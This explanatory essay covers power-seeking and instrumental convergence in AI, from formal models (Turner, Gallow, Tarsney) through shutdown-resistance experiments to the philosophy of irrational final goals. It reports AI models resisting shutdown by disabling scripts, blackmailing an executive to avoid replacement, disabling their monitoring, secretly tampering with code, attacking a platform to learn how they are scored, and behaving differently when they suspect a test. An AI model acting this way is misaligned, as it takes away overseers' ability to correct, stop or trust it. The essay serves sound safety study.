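The two models give the same result for the switch and the door. If the three values in Gallow's model come from the same distribution, Off is the best of the three outcomes with a probability of 1/3, which matches the two assignments out of six that favour the switch in Turner and colleagues' model. Gallow's even odds apply when we compare Off with either room alone, while the majority for the door appears when we compare Off with both rooms together.

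The majority also depends on the agent being able to choose its room, since a second room helps the agent only if it can choose between them. If the porter tosses a coin instead, the door is worth the average of the two rooms. Two of the six assignments then favour the switch and two favour the door. In the other two, Off is worth 2 and the rooms are worth 1 and 3, so the switch and the door are equally good.

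They do disagree about what an agent may care about. Suppose an agent can already enter Room A, and a free key would also let it enter Room B. If it cares only about which room it ends up in, it wants the key if it prefers Room B and is otherwise indifferent. A grand-world version has three outcomes: Room A without the key, Room A with the key, and Room B with the key. If their values come from the same distribution, the first is best a third of the time, so a third of random agents would refuse the free key because they prefer being in Room A without it.

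That figure seems high for a harmless key. It is high because the model treats "Room A with the key" and "Room A without the key" as no more alike than two different rooms. An agent that cares mainly about rooms and only slightly about keys will seldom refuse the key. Gallow is right that we shouldn't assume agents are indifferent to their own acts, but it is also a strong assumption that the values of nearly identical outcomes are independent. The true share for a given kind of agent might lie anywhere between the two models' figures, or outside that range if the agent's makers taught it to avoid keys.

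The models also differ in their assumptions. Turner and colleagues start with an environment in which shutdown is an end state and survival leaves more states within reach. Gallow doesn't assume that survival or resources have this advantage in the decisions Sia will face, so although he finds a bias towards later choices, he doesn't call it a bias towards power.

### A partial ranking of power

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the convergence thesis while assuming less about an agent's desires than Gallow does. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its goals come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution treats all outcomes alike, so a set of goals remains equally probable if its values are swapped between outcomes. It doesn't rule out any range of goals in advance. And it gives zero probability to being indifferent between all outcomes,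 since such an agent would have no goals.

He then compares positions an agent might be in by the prospects each offers, where a prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes. He distinguishes four senses in which position X can give more power than position Y, and proves a different result for each.

| X gives more power than Y because | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's prospects and more | Chooses X more often than Y |
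| From any of Y's prospects, X allows a small shift towards any outcome | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers all of Y's prospects and more, once some outcomes have changed places | Chooses X at least as often as Y |
| X allows a small shift from any of Y's prospects in every direction, once some outcomes have changed places | Chooses X more often than Y |

The door belongs in the third row because it lacks the outcome Off but offers Room A, which can change places with Off, as well as Room B. The result for this row is weaker because an extra option can be useless. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. Going up gives the agent a 1/2 chance of the first, a 1/3 chance of the second and a 1/6 chance of the third. Going down lets it choose either chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more choice, but an agent goes down only if it prefers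 the second outcome to the first. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is equally likely to go up or down.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of every possible position by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In a second position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each.

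An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. Its expected value is 1 in the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome, but only 11/12 in the second. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected value is only 1/9 in the first position, but 1/4 in the second. So the easily pleased agent prefers the first position because it protects against the worst outcome, and the other agent prefers the second because it offers a better chance of the best one. We can't say which position random agents would usually prefer unless we know which kind is more common.

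Because such trade-offs are common, Tarsney thinks his positive results may have limited use for prediction. They become more useful if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser in his model would prefer another position to absolute power, and power that comes very close is nearly as attractive. An agent in a poor position might accept large risks to get it. But if an agent lives among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up a quiet life, knowing that power is generally useful may not help much in predicting what it will do.

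Tarsney's model, like Turner and colleagues', leaves out desires about the agent's own acts. If an agent could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, we could never be certain that it would seek any. But Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion. The two possibilities would then roughly cancel out, and a random agent might still choose more power more often than less. He leaves a full answer to later work.

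Someone can have absolute power without making anyone else worse off. Tarsney describes a group ordering pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that they would accept any other toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a source of conflict when people want different things and won't give way, so we couldn't tell how many goals are dangerous even from an exact count of those that favour power.

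### One particular goal

A count of goals is most useful when we know almost nothing about an agent. If we know only that it must choose between the switch and the door, the models give us a reason to expect the door. The count stops mattering once we know what the agent wants, as with the treasured oak.

Partial knowledge can also reverse the odds. Suppose we learn only that the agent prefers Off to Room A. Three of the six assignments remain, and the agent presses the switch in two of them, so the chance that it does so rises from 1/3 to 2/3. We usually know much more than this about a designed or trained agent, so Thorstad concludes that arguments about power-seeking need more substantial assumptions about how agents learn and what they come to want.

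Whether the count shows how risky it is to aim for a particular goal and miss depends on how the designers miss. Suppose they want an agent to value Off at 3, Room A at 2 and Room B at 1. If a mistake shuffles the three values at random, the agent has a 2/3 chance of preferring the door. If the mistake changes each value by less than 0.5, the agent will still press the switch.

Changing "I stop now" to "I am never restarted" is neither kind of mistake. The new goal adds an outcome that was not part of the first. In the model, Off is a terminal state, so nobody can restart the agent and the two goals lead to the same choice. The choices could differ only if the model included a state in which somebody turns the agent back on and an action that could prevent it.

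## Would agents with power-undermining goals be built, and what do experiments show?

Developers train agents, test them and keep the useful ones, so the goals of agents in use are not a random sample of all possible goals. An agent that wants to stop, do nothing or become stupid does little work and may not last long, so its developers will probably retrain or discard it. By this selection argument, most agents in use could have goals that favour power even if most possible goals worked against it.

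Suppose developers try out 1,000 agents, of which 900 have power-undermining goals and 100 have power-favouring goals. Only 1 per cent of the power-undermining agents do enough work to be worth keeping, compared with half of the power-favouring ones. The developers therefore keep 9 power-undermining agents and 50 power-favouring ones, so the share with power-favouring goals rises from 10 per cent to about 85 per cent. The developers chose agents that kept working on long jobs, for which time and resources are useful, and didn't choose any agent for its interest in power.

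Training may also reward power-seeking more directly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that seeking power often leads to outcomes that developers reward, so training could encourage it when it is discreet or nobody is watching closely. It cites a 2023 study in which language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions.

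Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives an older example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated room. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked up ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could have used them to climb in. Carlsmith cautions that it isn't clear how much planning these AIs did, and that nobody was trying to discourage them from taking control of the objects.

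### What selection leaves in place

Selection removes a goal only if the goal is a handicap while selection is going on. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Ackley and Littman evolved simulated agents in a world where trees hid them from predators. The agents became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved to death rather than leave them. The attachment had helped them when they were young, and its fatal effect came too late for evolution to remove it. Similarly, an AI that wanted to shut down in ten years could pass every test its developers gave it this year.

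A goal can also work against power without making an agent idle, as with the agent that wants to own nothing but also wants to understand mathematics. Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking AI does useful work because its makers keep the off switch out of reach until the work is done. The selection argument is strong against agents that want only to stop or do nothing and are free to do so, but it is much weaker against agents whose makers have arranged for them to be useful.

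Developers also discard agents that visibly seek power, and Carlsmith expects training to select strongly against power-seeking that people can observe. If the developers in the example discard nine in ten of the 50 agents with power-favouring goals, 5 remain alongside the 9 with power-undermining goals, and the share with power-favouring goals falls to about 36 per cent. Those 5 remain because the developers did not see them seek power. Some may have hidden what they were doing, and others may have had no opportunity worth taking during the tests.

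Carlsmith adds that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a good goal. An agent that understands its situation may expect that doing well in training will lead to its release and to more influence. Many goals would then give it a reason to behave well, but few of them involve caring about good behaviour for its own sake. He allows that the agents that perform best might instead be those that care about what their developers are testing for.

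### Are there useful goals that have no use for power?

If selection removes idle agents, a developer who wants safety needs goals that are useful to people but give the agent no use for power. Thorstad attributes to Carlsmith the view that such goals are hard to identify. Carlsmith himself expects that if an AI system makes plans, understands how power would affect them, and pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, it will usually also have reasons to seek power they didn't intend. He presents this as an empirical claim with possible exceptions.

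One of his examples is a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns. During certain storms, a fault in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A. This could do serious harm, but the system isn't seeking power in the relevant sense. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted people who tried to take the grid away from it.

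Carlsmith describes two ways the system might avoid seeking power. It might never consider plans that involve doing so, or its goal might be one on which those plans score badly. He is doubtful about relying on the first, which he calls "a delicate dance", because the system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, and still ignore this every time it made a plan.

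Short-term goals are a more promising way to make power-seeking plans score badly, because power often takes time to acquire and use. Carlsmith thinks they might well help, but that people will want to automate long-term work, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments. He also thinks training on tasks with many steps seems likely to produce agents that care about the long term, even if nobody intends it. Systems with short-term goals could handle parts of a long project while people supervised the whole, but he expects competition to push developers towards automating more of it.

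The claim that useful goals give agents reasons to seek power seems wrong for small jobs and plausible for large ones. Delivering one carton of milk is useful, but the agent that does it has no use for a faster vehicle. An agent keeping a dairy profitable for ten years has many uses for money, information and influence over its suppliers. Developers can avoid some of the risk by giving agents only small jobs, but then they couldn't use agents for large ones such as running a dairy.

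Thorstad replies, as in his bank example, that an agent may have other goals that oppose harm. The agent running the dairy might leave a neighbour's land alone even if seizing it would help the business.

Thorstad tested this informally on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model. He gave it the task from Russell's example, curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and said that its goal was to save lives and end suffering. This shows only that the model could recognise the right answer. Carlsmith argues that the harder problem is making capable systems pursue what people want for its own sake.

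Scruples also restrain agents more from doing harm than from gaining power. Carlsmith remarks that most people don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An agent with many decent goals might likewise accept any power that was easy to get and hurt nobody, in which case its goals would favour power without being dangerous.

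### Interrupting a mathematics test

In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* described the theoretical case for power-seeking as relatively strong and the empirical evidence as weak, with no convincing examples from the real world. Researchers have since run many experiments in which they give a language model a task and then an opportunity to resist human control.

Thorstad considers the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research the most comprehensive of these. They asked thirteen models to solve a list of mathematics problems, and each model had to run a command to see the next problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which it could do by disabling the script.

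The most capable models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task only reduced the rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the message added that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

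The place where the instruction appears also seems to matter. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, reports that some models resisted shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. According to a summary by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, models in the original study resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers set general instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This difference may explain the gap.

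Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from these results. No model had to do significant harm to keep going, the study used a single task, most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from Grok 4, and even clearer instructions removed the remaining resistance. The first reason seems the strongest, because disabling a script that would stop a model from finishing a few sums is far from disempowering anyone, and a model with the scruples Thorstad describes might do the first but refuse to do the second.

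### Finishing the task or staying alive?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argued that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a wish to survive did. The models had one instruction to finish the problems and another to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When the researchers made clear which instruction took priority and how to comply with it, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. They complied even when told that a more capable system would permanently replace them. The three models also complied every time under the original instructions when the shutdown came after the task instead of during it.

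In December 2025, a participant in a one-week BlueDot project repeated part of this work on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, and in none of 100 runs with clearer ones modelled on Google DeepMind's. A hundred runs can't rule out rare resistance, since a model that resisted 3 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of never resisting in 100 runs.

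Other results are harder to explain by unclear instructions. In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies in a simulated company, where each model had an ordinary business task and access to fictional emails. In the best-known case, which Chin (2026) outlines in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to achieve its assigned goal. According to *The Law of Stop*, leading models blackmailed the executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs.

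Lynch and colleagues also varied whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. Some models sometimes resorted to blackmail when the only threat was replacement, even though replacing them wouldn't have changed the company's goals. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but didn't prevent it.

We can compare the results with what two imaginary agents would do. One wants only to do what its users or employers ask, and the other wants to keep running for its own sake.

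| Situation | Agent that wants to do what people ask | Agent that wants to keep running | What models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown arrives after the task | Complies | Resists | Complied (Rajamanoharan and Nanda) |
| Clear instructions to allow shutdown, with permanent replacement to follow | Complies | Resists | Complied (Rajamanoharan and Nanda) |
| Mathematics test, with a warning that the model will never run again | Behaves as before | Resists more | Resisted more (Palisade, according to Chin) |
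| Replacement without a conflict of goals | Accepts it | May use blackmail | Sometimes used blackmail (Lynch and colleagues) |

Neither agent fits every row, but the rows cover different models and settings, so they don't show one model behaving inconsistently. A warning that a model will never run again could also make it think the task is more urgent, which would increase its resistance even if it had no wish to survive. The blackmail cases are more troubling, because it is hard to think of a business task whose instructions, read fairly, would allow threatening an executive.

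*Survive at All Costs* (2026) combines 20 fields of work, 10 roles for the AI and 5 kinds of crisis into 1,000 scenarios that threaten an agent's survival, and reports risky behaviour in most of the models it tests. But each agent also has a role to perform, so we couldn't tell from a high rate of misbehaviour whether it was trying to protect its role or its survival.

Training can change the results as much as wording can. Chin reports that the blackmail rate in Anthropic's test fell from 65 to 19 per cent after Anthropic trained Claude on examples of its safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. More recent Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. This supports Thorstad's view that a model can acquire restraints along with its tasks. But Anthropic also found other worrying behaviour in its agents, including secret tampering with code, so removing one harmful means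 to a goal may leave others.

### Shutdown requests in 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6. The researchers took recordings of agents partway through software tasks, inserted a message asking the agent to stop, and recorded what each model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the message came from its trusted operator. The study used 50 tasks from each of three collections, six messages and ten points of interruption, for 63,000 tests in total across the seven models.

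Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one collection, 1.4 per cent on another and 3.6 per cent on the third. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three, while the worst result was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. These rates are far below those of o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 in the mathematics test, but they don't show that newer models are safer, because the study didn't replicate Schlatter and colleagues' experiment. Biyani and colleagues asked models to stop and didn't give them a shutdown script to disable.

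In tests without the signature check, Fable 5's resistance rate on the collection with the most resistance rose from zero to 23 per cent, and Qwen's rose to 47.5 per cent. What looks like resistance can be caution about who is giving the orders, since a model may have good reason to ignore a message it can't verify. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read for their work, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in only one.

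Some models carried on even after verifying the request, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure to comply. The reasons they gave often concerned the task, and putting the task first accounted for 12 to 26 per cent of the failures, depending on the collection. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because its finished work was "unsubmitted". When the same model received a message saying that its budget was nearly used up and that it should stop, it decided to work faster.

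Models complied most often when told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. We should expect this if unfinished work was their main reason to continue, since a cancelled task leaves no work to protect. But the cancellation message also differed from the others in wording, which weakens this evidence. The reasons models stated may also not be their real ones, and in one collection models gave no reason in about half of the failures.

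### Is an assigned task a final goal?

All these experiments gave models tasks, but a model that solves mathematics problems at a user's request may not have solving them as a final goal. Its final goal might be to do what the user wants. Suppose that is all it cares about, and it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the user would rather have the answers than an obedient shutdown. It should then disable the shutdown script. If a clearer instruction reduces the chance to 2 per cent, it should allow the shutdown. In both cases it has the same final goal and places no value on its own survival.

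If a model takes its goals from its instructions, people can add restraints in the same way, and GPT-5's perfect record after one extra sentence is encouraging. If it has a goal of its own that persists across conversations, an instruction may only teach it when to hide that goal. Chin describes tests by Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, tried to disable its monitoring about 5 per cent of the time when it had strong instructions to pursue its goal, and less than 1 per cent of the time without them.

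Even a model with no lasting goals could be dangerous. If almost every long task gives it a new reason to avoid interruption, it will resist interruption in many conversations without wanting to survive in general. People would then have to anticipate and forbid every harmful way of doing each task.

Events outside shutdown tests leave the same uncertainty about final goals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored. An agent could want to know this to do its assigned task, to get a high score for its own sake, or to serve some further purpose.

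Models may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning, which suggests that tests can understate the problem. Biyani and colleagues had other models judge how much their recordings looked like tests. Recordings of real developers' work looked less like tests than the standard benchmarks, but were considerably easier to recognise as tests once they contained a shutdown request.

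Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent could score perfectly in their study by manipulating people into never asking it to stop. They suggest testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals, and models told to pursue goals of their own choosing. To test the contrast between the sand counter and the agent that wants to stop directly, researchers would also have to give the same model each of these goals in turn, offer it the same chances to gain power, and see whether it took them only when its goal was to count sand.

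## Which final goals have philosophers called irrational, and why?

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) denied that any final goal could be irrational, even one that many people would call irrational, such as counting sand for its own sake. He held that reason deals only with truth and falsity. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but he thought a desire represents nothing. He wrote that his anger no more refers to something else than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. Since a desire can't be true or false, he argued, it can't contradict reason, so it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

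Hume accepted that a desire could loosely be called unreasonable in two situations. Someone may want a fruit because he wrongly believes it is delicious, or he may choose means that won't get him what he wants. In both cases Hume blamed the person's judgement and expected the desire to give way once the person saw the mistake. The sand counter need not make either mistake, since it knows what sand is and counts it well.

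In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) replies that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. He thinks a person's reason for doing something is usually whatever makes it worth doing, and seldom just that he wants to do it. For example, someone might read a book because it is witty. On this view, a desire can be irrational in a way that Hume overlooked if it gives the person no reason to act.

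Parfit admits that he stretches the word "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", and that irrationality in this sense is a matter of degree. He considers the remaining difference trivial if a follower of Hume rejects the word but agrees that some desires provide no good reasons. He also accepts that an irrational desire can provide a reason indirectly. A claustrophobic man in a lift may know that he is in no danger and still have a reason to get out, because he intensely dislikes being there.

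### Arbitrary lines

Parfit's best-known example is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. He cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows how much the agony will hurt, that he is the one who will suffer it, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational because the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

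The criticism concerns the Tuesday-indifferent man's preference between pains, not what he finds painful. Parfit says it can't be irrational to love or hate cold showers, or to hate the sound of squeaking chalk. It can even be rational to choose the worse of two pains, for instance as a penance or to become tougher, but the Tuesday-indifferent man has no such purpose.

Since nobody is like this, Parfit compares him with people who are a little less strange. Most people's concern for the future fades gradually with distance. Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about every part of the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man prefers three weeks of pain in 13 months to two weeks of pain in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Parfit thinks it may be defensible to care less about a pain because it is further away, but he can't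 see how a pain could matter half as much because it comes in week 53 instead of week 52.

Another of Parfit's characters has Within-a-Mile-Altruism. He gives generously to victims of fires and floods who live less than a mile from his home, but nothing to those who live a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he cares much less about people further away, not to limit what he spends on charity. Parfit doesn't consider it irrational to care more about one's own community than about strangers, as many people do, but he says the one-mile line is arbitrary.

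This charge depends on a judgement about which differences matter. Belonging to someone's community and living within a mile of him are both relations to that person. A critic has to explain why only the first justifies greater concern. That seems possible, since members of a community often share a history and depend on each other, but the explanation relies on a view about what is worth caring about.

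Parfit also says that having no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational. The man who helps everyone within a mile may therefore be irrational while a complete egoist isn't, so whether a person counts as irrational need not depend on how much harm they do.

### Ends with nothing good about them

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask him what for, he replies that he just wants it. Anscombe thinks anyone who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it. He might see it as a symbol of something, or want something to call his own. She holds that people can only want what they see as good in some way. If he sees nothing good about the mud, it is unclear what he means by saying he wants it.

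Anscombe's objection is therefore closer to a charge of unintelligibility than of irrationality. It makes little difference to predictions about an artificial agent. If a machine reliably planned to obtain mud, we could predict its actions by treating mud as its final goal, even if Anscombe was right that it didn't really want the mud.

Warren Quinn accepts that someone might behave in this way but denies that the person would have a reason to. In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), he imagines being disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off, though not in order to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn can't see how this disposition gives him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. He is arguing against the view that a desire is only a state that pushes a person towards some behaviour, and that such a state is enough to make the behaviour rational.

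Parfit similarly says that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring, and even more irrational to desire something worth avoiding. He imagines someone who wants to suffer great pain in the future. Unlike a masochist, this person knows that he won't enjoy the pain or benefit from it in any way, and that he will very much want it to stop.

Real examples are harder to find. Some people at the edge of a precipice feel an urge to jump although they have no wish to die. Parfit thinks this urge may be irrational, but not if it is a desire to soar through the air, since we can rationally envy birds. He also discusses a claim that certain Japanese couples leap to their deaths at the height of ecstasy. He says that if they want their lives to end at the best point, the desire is unusual but not clearly irrational.

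Parfit also accepts some whims. He borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which someone wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea. Parfit calls this "an excellent whim".

By this standard, we can't tell whether the sand counter's goal is irrational just by knowing what the goal is. If the agent likes the idea of knowing the total, its goal may be no worse than parsley on the moon. If it is only disposed to count, it resembles Quinn's man with the radios. Whether it is irrational to want to shut down also depends on the case. Death can be worth desiring if it ends agony, but it is harder to find anything good about being off for an agent that doesn't suffer and has no other reason to stop.

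### Indifference to future agony

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit also argues against subjectivism about reasons, which here means the view that people have reason only to satisfy their present desires. He imagines a person who knows that some event would cause him a period of agony but has no desire to avoid it, even after thinking carefully about all the facts. The agony wouldn't interfere with anything else he wants. According to Edward's paper on the argument, its premises are that this person has a reason to avoid the agony and that subjectivism implies he has none. If both are true, subjectivism is false.

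The argument also applies to someone who is indifferent to his future agony on every day of the week. He draws no arbitrary line between days, but Parfit would say that he is still ignoring a very strong reason to avoid that agony.

A subjectivist could respond by counting future desires as well as present ones. The person will desperately want the agony to stop when it comes, so he would have a reason to prevent it now. This gives the right answer about agony but has awkward results in other cases. Suppose a young woman wants to give her money away but expects to become greedy in middle age. If her future desires count as much as her present ones, she already has a reason to save money for her greedy years. A subjectivist could instead deny that the indifferent person has any reason to avoid agony, but most people find that very hard to believe.

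The word "irrational" is also harder to apply when people have false beliefs. Parfit (2001) distinguishes what people have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for them to do, which depends on their beliefs. If someone believes that a poisonous pill is aspirin, it may be rational for him to take it although he has a strong reason not to. Parfit thinks the two coincide when people know the relevant facts, which is why he specifies that the man in the Tuesday case has no false beliefs.

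### Ends that conflict with each other

A set of preferences can also be irrational even when none of them is strange on its own. Parfit's example is a set of preferences that form a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples, and will pay a penny to exchange any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple, pays to exchange it for a plum, pays again to exchange the plum for a pear, and pays a third time to get the apple back. It is now three pence poorer with the same apple, which is worse by its own standards.

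Competing aims alone don't amount to this fault. Someone who wants both to finish a novel and to go out can decide which matters more tonight. The agent with the fruit can't rank its three options, because it considers each one worse than one of the others.

| Ground of the charge | Example | What the critic has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary distinction | Ignoring pain on future Tuesdays, or suffering more than a mile away | The day or the distance is no reason to care less |
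| Nothing good about the end | A saucer of mud, turning on radios | Wanting something doesn't by itself make it worth having |
| Disregard of a strong reason | Not caring about one's future agony | Agony gives people a reason to avoid it whether or not they care |
| Conflict among the agent's own ends | Preferring apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples | Nothing about which ends are worth having |

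An agent's final goals are at fault by its own standards only if they conflict with each other. If a critic tells the Tuesday-indifferent man that the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony, he can agree that he has no further reason and still prefer it. To call this a mistake, the critic has to use a standard that the man may not accept.

The man's preferences never contradict each other at any single moment, but Parfit's description leaves room for them to conflict over time, because he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him throughout every Tuesday. Suppose he is due to have a mildly painful operation on Wednesday. On Monday he pays $5 to move it to Tuesday, when it will be agonising. On Tuesday, as the surgeon begins, he pays another $5 to move it back. He ends up with the Wednesday operation and $10 less, which is worse by his standards on either day than leaving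 the booking alone.

### Street's coherent eccentric

Sharon Street defends such an agent in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks that what people have reason to do depends on their own values. Realists about reasons, who hold that some reasons exist whatever anyone values, challenge her with "ideally coherent eccentrics", who have bizarre values but make no mistakes by their own standards. Street has to say that these people are not overlooking any reasons. She tries to make this easier to accept by describing the Tuesday-indifferent man in much more detail.

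The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that Sharon Street distinguishes two versions of a man who doesn't care about his suffering on future Tuesdays. In one, his preferences change at midnight. The earlier man arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer to avoid a lesser pain on another day, and the Tuesday self tries to undo the plan. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body every Tuesday. Something seems wrong here, but the problem may be that the earlier man treats his Tuesday self badly, rather than that his preference is irrational.

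In the other version, a man called Indy remains indifferent during Tuesday itself. Perhaps because of a peculiar evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday. He still feels it, but he stays calm and doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, rather like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. Since he won't mind the pain when it comes, it seems sensible for him to schedule his operation for Tuesday. Street argues that once we imagine Indy in this much detail, he no longer seems so obviously irrational.

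The post objects that Indy's experiences are different on Tuesdays, so he may be choosing less suffering rather than favouring a day of the week. Even in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped caring about pain and infer that it was Tuesday. According to the post, a fair test would involve someone whose pain feels the same every day, and who is indifferent to it only because it happens on a Tuesday. If that person wrongly believed it was Wednesday, a Tuesday pain would be just as agonising as any other.

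In the post, Indy then has to choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. An experience machine, which can give him any experience, will make him believe that Tuesday is Wednesday if necessary, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but he no longer seems reasonable if he chooses Tuesday.

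This is a strong objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man. Indy also differs from Parfit's man, who minds his pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. But the objection doesn't prove that real Tuesday-indifference is irrational. For that, the post relies on an intuition that nearly everyone shares. Street can reply that the intuition reflects how much people care about their own suffering on every day of the week. Hume similarly warned that people easily mistake their calm desires, such as the general desire for what is good, for the workings of reason. A realist would answer that people care about their suffering every day because it really is equally bad every day. Street and the realist can agree about everything the man believes, feels and does.

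### Would a very intelligent agent give up such ends?

Some people use Parfit's example to cast doubt on the orthogonality thesis. They argue that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would stop being indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. Similarly, they say, an extremely intelligent machine would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal. The argument assumes moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. It also assumes that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover which things these are and that the discovery would change what it wanted.

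Parfit uses the example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays to argue that a preference can be irrational even if the person who has it knows the facts and thinks clearly. The man already knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary label, but this doesn't change his preference. The example therefore doesn't show that a very intelligent agent must also be rational in this sense. Assuming that it must be would be circular, because the orthogonality thesis calls that assumption into question.

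Parfit discusses a similar assumption. Some philosophers hold that people have most reason to do what they would want to do if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. These philosophers might say that nobody who was thinking clearly would have an irrational desire. If this is part of what they mean by "thinking clearly", it is trivially true, and they first have to decide which desires are irrational. If they mean it as a prediction about people, Parfit says its truth is "hard to predict". Anyone who makes this claim about intelligent machines has to choose between the same two meanings.

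Bostrom replies that the Tuesday-indifferent man could still be very intelligent, even if he is insensitive to some objective reason. Similarly, Bostrom says that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a superintelligent agent might lack the ability to understand them fully.

He also doesn't need Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without forming such beliefs. Its mind might also contain nothing like human beliefs and desires.

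Defenders of the argument from realism respond that intelligence usually isn't so selective. An agent able to take over the world would have to know calculus and a great deal of logic, so they see no reason it couldn't discover moral truths too. They also point out that evolution shaped people to have children, not to do philosophy, yet people can conclude through reasoning that Tuesday-indifference is irrational. They think our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser shows little, because we can also imagine a brilliant person who denies evolution.

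The comparison with calculus is weaker than it looks. If the sand counter gets its calculus wrong, its machines break down and it counts fewer grains, so its own goal gives it a reason to correct the mistake. But failing to see that counting sand is pointless doesn't make it count fewer grains. It might even learn everything philosophers have written about worthwhile ends, because this would help it predict what people will do, and still not be motivated by it.

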